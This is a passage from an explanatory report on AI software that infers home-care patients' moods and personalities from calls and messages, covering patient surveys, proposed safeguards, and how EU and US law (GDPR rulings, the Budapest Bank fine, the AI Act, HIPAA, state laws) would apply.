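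Recording can also change the conversation. The nurses whom Zolnoori and colleagues interviewed in 2022, only three in all, thought it could affect how they communicated. Some clinicians in the study by Spens and colleagues suspected that patients would be less willing to raise sensitive subjects. A patient who doesn't mention her incontinence because she is being recorded may miss the chance to have it treated, and a mood score wouldn't make up for that.

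The argument for recording is strong in cases of abuse. Simon and colleagues imagine a device that records a care worker yelling at an old woman who has bruises on her arms. The worker says the bruises came from grabbing her to prevent a fall, and the recording doesn't rule that out. A family might well decide that evidence of possible abuse is worth the intrusion, but they would need the recording and someone to listen to it, and a personality profile would add nothing.

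### What do people accept?

Surveys tend to find that people like the idea of monitoring but worry about the data. The largest recent survey on emotion recognition in home care is *Conditional acceptance of emotion-recognition-enabled smart care devices* (Yi, Song and colleagues, 2026). It asked 506 adults in China, only eight of them over 60, about hypothetical devices. Most said they would try one, but more than half worried that emotional data could leak or be misused, and more than half distrusted the devices' accuracy.

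Fewer studies have involved older people who have lived with sensors. *Older Adults' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Passive Sensors to Measure Loneliness* (Cho, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports on 17 people in Philadelphia who had motion detectors, sleep mats and other sensors at home for six months. Most hardly noticed them. Some asked what the information was for, and one said of loneliness that "the system can't detect it". All 17 had volunteered to have the sensors, none of which recorded speech.

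Two mental health surveys had less favourable results. *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis* surveyed people in the UK with experience of psychosis, and *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* surveyed a representative sample of US adults.

| Study | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | 506 adults in China | Imaginary care devices that recognise emotions | 87% would try one; 58% worried about leaks or misuse |
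| *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* | 500 US adults | AI in mental health care | 49% thought it might be beneficial |
| *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis* | People in the UK with experience of psychosis | Monitoring of symptoms | 60% accepted apps and 65% wearables; under 50% accepted passive sensing |
| Spens and colleagues | 206 Black home care patients in New York | Joining a real study with recordings | 34% agreed on the phone |
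| Cho and colleagues | 17 people aged 67 to 84 | Sensors they had lived with | Generally accepted, with doubts about privacy and accuracy |

Patients deciding about a real recording agreed much less often than internet users imagining a device. The groups and requests differ too much to tell how much of the gap comes from the choice being real rather than hypothetical, but an agency shouldn't use the internet users' 87% to predict what its own patients will accept.

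People also care who receives the information. When Yi and colleagues asked for a single preference, 49% chose to share emotional data with family, 27% with doctors or caregivers, 14% would share only alerts about something abnormal, and 10% would share nothing. Monteiro and colleagues found that people's average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the chatbot company used an inference, but 2.58 when advertisers did. *A review of older adults' acceptance of health monitoring tools* notes that some older people don't want relatives or health workers to see their data.

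Patients can be comfortable with a device without knowing what it infers about them. In *I had eyes on me to help me*, older people with mild cognitive impairment worried that a monitor would record them undressed, and relaxed when they learned that it recorded only silhouettes. Most had no concerns about how it collected data. A mood score doesn't show a patient's body, so it may not cause the worry that prompts people to ask questions.

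### The case for passive monitoring

Passive monitoring could help people who have nobody to look after them or to notice, for example, that they have stopped cooking. Cho and colleagues cite estimates that 24% of Americans aged 65 and over living in the community are socially isolated and that 43% of those aged 60 and over feel lonely. Kintsugi argued that clinicians rarely screen for depression, and claimed that undetected depression makes chronic diseases two to eight times as expensive to treat.

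A system that asks for consent will leave some patients out. Those who declined to join the New York study tended to be sicker, so an opt-in service could miss many of the people who need help most. Some patients also hide their distress, and software might detect it if they don't know they are being monitored.

The last point is also an objection, because it means overriding someone's decision to keep a feeling private. That might be defensible if the software were accurate and the danger immediate, but current mood scores are far from accurate. The need for natural speech doesn't justify secrecy either, since all the patients in the New York study had agreed to wear a microphone and some said they forgot it was there.

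Isolated patients might also prefer a visitor. An agency with money for monitoring could offer a second weekly phone call and ask patients which they would like.

### Would the proposed safeguards work?

With on-device processing, a tablet in the patient's home or the agency's own computer analyses the speech and passes on only the result, so the speech recognition company and the analysis service receive nothing. With the invented figures used earlier, cutting the holders from six to four lowers the five-year risk of a leak from 45% to 33%, and any leak outside the home or agency would contain labels instead of conversations. But the label "sad" would still reach the nurse, the record and the daughter, so this method does much more to keep the patient's words private than to keep her inferred mood private.

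Less detailed data can also make a tool less useful. The review of monitoring tools describes cameras that capture only outlines, which feel less intrusive but may miss a fall or the start of an illness.

Deleting recordings sooner limits how much a thief can take. An agency that records a weekly call with a patient has 104 recordings after two years if it keeps them all, but only four or five if it deletes each one after 30 days. But deletion also destroys evidence the patient could use to challenge a label. If she learns in June that she was labelled "hostile" because of a call in March, nobody can listen to the call again. The agency should therefore delete the label along with the recording, unless she or a clinician has confirmed it.

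Separate consent for inference would let a patient agree to some uses and refuse others. Simon and colleagues recommend unbundling functions in this way. The hypothetical patient might answer four questions:

- May we record the call?
- May software turn it into text?
- May software guess your mood from it?
- May your daughter see the guess?

The patient could agree to the first two, so that her nurse has accurate notes, and refuse the others. Four spoken questions are manageable, but forty would recreate the problem of long agreements that people don't read.

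Simon and colleagues also suggest a visible sign that monitoring is on and regular chances to switch the monitoring off. This would help visitors and care workers as well as patients. The sign would need careful design, because people in the Philadelphia study complained about sensors flashing in their eyes at night. On a phone call, a spoken reminder would serve the same purpose.

The National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026) calls for explicit consent to in-home sensors and for users to be told who can see their data. It also found very few rigorous, independent evaluations of AI tools for home care. Without such evaluations, even an honest agency can't tell patients how often a product is wrong, which makes informed consent difficult.

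Showing patients their scores is the only one of these safeguards that deals directly with false labels. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted to tell the chatbot that an inference was wrong, because she had asked about the subject only once. A patient could likewise dispute the label "sad", ideally in conversation with her nurse, since reading that software has labelled you lonely or neurotic can hurt. The same participant was shocked by an inference that she might be socially isolated.

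A patient's agreement wouldn't prove that a score is right, because people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves, as Forer's students did. If she disagrees with the label, the agency should still have to remove it from the care record and the daughter's app, and tell anyone else who has received it.

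## What does the law allow?

As of December 2026, neither EU nor US law bans home care agencies outright from scoring their patients' moods or personalities. An agency in the European Union must meet strict conditions on health data and follow further rules if the software analyses voices. In the United States, the rules depend on who pays for the care and which state the patient lives in.

Suppose the hypothetical patient's agency scores her mood from the Friday calls and her personality from her messages.

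### When is a score health data?

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information about an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments. An inferred label such as "sad" is therefore the patient's personal data, even though she never supplied it.

Health data gets extra protection. The GDPR defines it as data related to someone's physical or mental health, including the care they receive, that reveals something about their health status. Two rulings show how far this protection extends to inferences.

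In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU Court of Justice held that the strict rules on sensitive data also cover data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, through comparison or deduction. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests. The ethics commission would have published the declaration online with his partner's name, from which a reader could work out his sexual orientation.

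Case C-21/23 (2024) concerned a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon. The Court held that customers' names, delivery addresses and order details were health data. A customer might have been buying for someone else, but the Court considered it enough that the order probably revealed something about the customer's own health.

In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court held that the strict rules apply whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a vendor can't avoid them by arguing that its mood scores are unreliable.

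None of these cases concerned mood or personality scores, so applying them to the patient takes some judgement:

| Output | Is it health data? |
|---|---|
| "Signs of depression" | Yes, because it describes a possible illness |
| "Sad", in a care record that a nurse uses | Very probably, because the nurse would read it as a sign of her mental health |
| Neuroticism at the 88th percentile | Arguable, but likely if the agency uses it to predict anxiety or depression |
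| Openness at the 35th percentile | Probably not by itself |

The agency could rarely avoid the strict rules, even when scoring a trait like openness. The messages it feeds into the software mention the patient's hip, sleep and nurse, so they are health data before the software scores them.

### Legal basis, impact assessment and access

The law generally bans processing health data, with a short list of exceptions. To process this data, the agency needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of these exceptions. Two of the exceptions could realistically apply here.

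The first is the patient's explicit consent, which must be freely given. As discussed earlier, this is difficult when she depends on the agency for her care. The second covers processing that is necessary for health or social care, under a duty of professional secrecy. The agency would have to explain why it needs software to infer her mood when the person phoning her could ask how she feels. A personality profile would be even harder to justify as necessary.

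The agency must also assess the risks to patients before it starts if these are likely to be high. EU regulators' guidance lists nine warning signs, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. This plan has at least four, because it scores people, uses sensitive data, involves vulnerable patients and relies on new technology. If the assessment finds a high risk that the agency can't reduce, it must consult the regulator before starting.

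The patient can ask for a copy of her scores and should normally receive it within a month. The Court held in 2023 (C-154/21) that people can generally also demand the names of the organisations that received their data, so she could find out which of the six organisations on the call's route hold the label.

She can also ask the agency to correct inaccurate data, but a mood label is hard to disprove, so withdrawing consent is often more effective. If consent was the only legal basis for the scores, the agency must then stop producing them and, if she asks, delete them.

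Stronger rights apply when a computer makes a decision with serious effects on someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, these rules might still apply to an agency that cut the patient's visits mainly because of a score, even if a manager signed the form. In another credit case (C-203/22, 2025), the Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A vendor would struggle to explain these if its model works on unnamed audio features.

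### The Hungarian fine

In the closest real case to the Friday calls, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) in February 2022 for analysing the emotions of people who phoned customer service. The law firm CMS lists it as the country's highest GDPR fine in its review of Hungarian enforcement.

The authority's summary, published by the European Data Protection Board as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (EDPB, 2022), describes how the system worked. The bank recorded every call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and staff chose whom to phone back. The system kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

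The bank did not tell callers about the analysis, and they had no way to object to it. The authority found that the bank knew this when it planned the system. In its impact assessment, the bank had concluded that the analysis posed a high risk to people's rights, but it did not put the safeguards it listed into practice.

The bank had claimed a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires weighing the organisation's interests against those of the people affected. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) reports that the bank never weighed these interests. The EDPB's account suggests that the bank did assess them, but inadequately. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and to make the rest of its processing comply with the GDPR.

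The bank also used the results to rate the work of its call-handling staff, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the authority required a separate balancing of interests for employees because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable. The think tank also notes that the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not as a specially protected type.

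A care agency would therefore be in a worse legal position than the bank, because its calls contain health data, for which a legitimate interest is never enough. The decision doesn't bind regulators in other countries, though, and much of it was based on the bank's secrecy. It doesn't settle whether an agency could lawfully do the same analysis if it told its patients and let them refuse.

### The AI Act covers voices but not typed text

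The AI Act, an EU law adopted in 2024, adds rules for "emotion recognition systems", which are AI systems meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data is data from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A person's voice and typing rhythm count as biometric data, but the words they say or type do not.

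The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that judges callers' satisfaction from the tone, pitch and volume of their voices as emotion recognition, even if it never identifies the caller. They exclude software that infers emotions from typed text to describe the tone of an article. The guidelines are a draft, and only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

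The table applies the definitions to the patient.

| What the software does | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Infers her mood from the sound of Friday's call | Emotion recognition |
| Infers her mood from how she types | Emotion recognition |
| Infers her mood from the words of her messages | Not emotion recognition |
| Infers her mood from a transcript of the call | Unclear |
| Detects pain or fatigue in her voice | Not emotion recognition |
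| Sorts her into a personality type by her voice | Possibly "biometric categorisation" |
| Infers her personality from her messages | Neither |

Transcribed speech is the hardest case to classify. A vendor could argue that its scoring model processes only text, but the product as a whole takes in speech and outputs an estimate of mood. Current models that process audio directly are easier to classify.

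It is also unclear whether products like Kintsugi's, which detect depression, count as emotion recognition under the law. The law excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the draft adds that identifying whether a person is sick isn't emotion recognition. But according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices treat detecting depression at work as prohibited emotion recognition.

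The Future of Privacy Forum found the 2025 guidelines unclear on whether "mood" is different from emotion. The 2026 draft makes it harder for vendors to argue that it is, because it lists a smart watch that monitors its wearer's mood as emotion recognition. The European Commission also rejects renaming emotions as "attitudes" to get around the law.

A more basic uncertainty is what "biometric" means. Under the GDPR, biometric data must allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, but under Recital 14, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If a court took that to mean that the data must identify someone, many mood tools would fall outside the definition. The Commission rejects this narrow reading, and the broader one fits the Act better, since the same recital mentions recognising emotions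 as a use of biometric data.

### Care workers on the same recording

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data in the workplace, but the ban does not protect customers. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives the example of a call centre, which may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions.

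The Friday phone calls record an agency employee as well as the patient. A nurse whose visit the agency records is also in a workplace, because the Commission interprets "workplace" as any physical or virtual space where people work. If the software scores every voice on a recording, the agency risks breaking the ban even if nobody looks at the workers' scores. Banned practices carry the largest fines under the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

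The 2025 guidelines cover this situation only briefly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they advise ensuring that no employees are tracked and that safeguards are sufficient. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* likewise concludes that organisations must prevent the detection of workers' emotions. In practice, the software would have to separate the speakers and discard the worker's voice before scoring anything. Software sometimes mixes up speakers, so an agency should test this step on its own calls.

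The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission reads narrowly. Therapeutic uses qualify only if the product has the CE mark of an approved medical device, and general monitoring of stress or burnout doesn't qualify. An agency therefore couldn't justify scoring its nurses' voices on the grounds of concern for their wellbeing.

The same agency could use software to infer the nurses' moods from their written notes without breaking this ban, because text isn't biometric data. It would still have to comply with the GDPR, and the Hungarian authority's concern about employees' weak position would apply just as much.

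### High-risk rules and the duty to inform

The Act classifies emotion recognition that it doesn't ban as "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. An agency that uses one must assign competent staff to oversee it and monitor how it performs.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late.

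| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring workers' emotions from biometric data | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor that launches a mood tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to meet the rules for its private customers. This gives agencies a reason to ask in their contracts for the evidence the rules would require.

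Text-based scores can also be high-risk because of how they are used. The Act lists AI that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to decide who gets essential public services, including health care. If a council let a personality score influence how many hours of home care someone receives, the score wouldn't be exempt just because it came from emails. A text-based depression detector could also be high-risk as a medical device.

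Providers of listed systems can claim an exemption if the system only does something minor, such as preparing files for a human decision. They can't claim it if the system does profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their health or behaviour. Scoring a patient's personality is clearly profiling.

The Digital Omnibus also now allows providers and users of AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A vendor could rely on this to check whether its tool overestimates depression in people with Parkinson's disease.

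The duty to inform already applies. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2026), an organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell everyone exposed to it, no later than when they are first exposed. This includes people whose recordings are analysed afterwards, so an agency that runs the software overnight, as Budapest Bank did, must still tell them. A daughter who joins the call must also be told. The notice must be clear and accessible, and can be spoken.

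The AI Act requires the agency only to disclose that the system is operating, while the GDPR requires it to explain the purpose of the analysis. The European Commission states explicitly that telling patients about the analysis doesn't make it lawful, so an agency that plays a recorded announcement still needs a legal basis.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty in most cases. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so an agency with a turnover of €10 million would face a fine of at most €300,000.

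The duty applies to organisations and professionals but not to people using AI for personal purposes, which leaves a gap for consumer products. If the patient's daughter buys a device that scores their video calls, the Act does not require her to tell her mother. Whether the company behind the device must do so may depend on whether the company or the family counts as the user of the system.

### The limits of HIPAA

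The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health insurers, the clearing houses that process claims, and care providers that send insurance claims or certain other transactions electronically. It also covers companies that handle patient data for any of these organizations or providers.

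HIPAA covers an agency that sends nurses and bills Medicare, but usually not one that provides companionship and cleaning for private payment, even if patients tell both the same things. Nor does it cover a company that sells a mood-scoring device directly to families.

If an agency is covered by HIPAA, a mood score in a patient's record is protected health information, whether it came from her voice or her messages. But HIPAA doesn't require her permission to use such information for treatment, payment or running the service. The agency could probably score her calls as part of her care without asking her, provided it had a suitable contract with the vendor.

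She has a right to see records that the agency uses to make decisions about her, normally within 30 days. She can also ask the agency to correct them. If the agency refuses because it considers the label accurate, she can add a statement of disagreement.

HIPAA's limits also stop applying once someone has removed enough identifying details. One accepted method is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names and voiceprints, provided the organisation doesn't know that the remaining data could identify someone. The Reddit experiments suggest that messages treated this way may still reveal a good deal.

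Where HIPAA doesn't apply, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers. In 2023 it required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health data with advertisers after promising to keep it private. This power is less useful when a company discloses mood scoring, even deep in its terms. Some voice products, such as Kintsugi's, also need review as medical devices.

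### State laws

Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) was written for companies that HIPAA does not cover. It applies to information about a person's physical or mental health, and expressly includes health information that an algorithm infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it is necessary for a service the person has requested, and separate consent to share it. A companionship agency in Seattle would probably need consent to score mood during a weekly phone call, because the scoring is hardly necessary for the call. Patients can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

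The Act does not distinguish between text and voice. It is less certain to cover a score for "neuroticism" than one for "signs of depression", because the neuroticism score would be covered only if it counted as information about the patient's mental health. The first lawsuit under the Act, against Amazon in 2025, concerned location data from phone apps, so it gives little indication of how courts will treat mood scores.

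Recording laws apply before any analysis starts. Federal law allows a call to be recorded if one person on it agrees, but California, Washington and several other states generally require everyone's consent for private conversations. In Washington, announcing the recording at the start counts as getting consent if the announcement is also recorded. That consent doesn't give permission under other laws to infer someone's mood.

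A vendor that can use calls for its own purposes creates another risk. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed over Google's software for customer-service calls, reasoning that Google could count as an outside listener because it was able to use the calls this way, whether or not it did. An agency can reduce this risk by choosing a vendor whose contract and systems rule out such use.

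Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A recording alone isn't a voiceprint, and software that measures pauses to guess a mood doesn't necessarily create a voiceprint. In 2022, though, a federal judge let a case go ahead against McDonald's over drive-through software that allegedly analysed customers' pitch and volume.

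The Illinois law excludes information captured from patients in health care settings and information collected for treatment under HIPAA. In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), the state's supreme court held that the second exclusion can also cover health workers' data. The law may therefore give less protection to a nurse recorded during a visit than to a customer recorded at a drive-through.

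In August 2025 Illinois went further with a law that prohibits licensed therapy professionals from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The prohibition has no exception for text. It applies to people who provide therapy, such as psychologists and clinical social workers, but not to physicians. A social worker who counsels the patient at home couldn't use the mood score, but a nurse who dresses her wound probably could.

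California comes closest to regulating personality scores by name. Its consumer privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, "psychological trends" or attitudes. Consumers can ask to see these inferences. The law exempts non-profits, many small businesses and most medical records, so it is more likely to apply to a large consumer company than to a local care agency.

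| State law | Mood from calls | Personality from messages |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, health data | Covered if it indicates mental health | Covered only if linked to health |
| Illinois, biometrics | Covered only if the software creates a voiceprint | Not covered |
| Illinois, therapy | Prohibited in therapy | Unclear for traits, prohibited for mental states |
| California, consumer privacy | Covered as an inference | Covered as an inference |

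In January 2026, Texas began requiring health care providers to disclose their use of AI in a patient's care, and California began requiring businesses covered by its privacy law to assess the risks before using personal information to train emotion-recognition technology. Neither rule bans inferring a patient's personality or emotional state from text or speech.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so an agency still has to follow the rules in its state unless Congress or a court overrides them.

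### Should text be regulated like voice?

The EU's choice to regulate emotion recognition only when it uses biometric data is controversial. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities objected to using AI to infer people's emotions from any kind of data, calling it "highly undesirable" and recommending a ban with narrow exceptions, such as for health.

There are good reasons to treat voice more strictly than text. People can choose their words but have little control over a tremor in their voice, and a microphone at home can record visitors as well as the patient. A rule covering all text would also apply to a great deal of ordinary software. For example, an agency that sorted its emails to find complaints might need the same documentation as one that analysed every patient's voice.

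But the Commission's reasons for concern also apply to text. It cites limited reliability and differences in how people express emotions across cultures and situations, and the tests described earlier found the same weaknesses in text. Choosing their words does little to protect people from inferences they can't foresee.

In Koch and colleagues' recordings, the words predicted mood better than pitch and loudness did, so EU law puts stricter rules on the less accurate method. A vendor could avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules and duty to inform by asking patients to type their answers, and still sell much the same mood score.

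Such a vendor would still be subject to the GDPR, which covers both text and voice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice the Act permits may still be unlawful under the GDPR. But the patient would lose the protection of the Act's requirement that the provider test and document the system. In the US, a company outside HIPAA that scores text may face few specific rules if its customers live in a state without a law like Washington's.

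For home care, a rule based on how an inference is used would make more sense than one based on the type of data behind it. The label "sad" has the same effect on a patient's care whether it came from her voice or her writing. The Illinois therapy law already regulates by use, as do the AI Act's rules on public services and medical devices. Lawmakers could do the same for any emotion or personality score that enters a care record, without regulating every program that sorts email.
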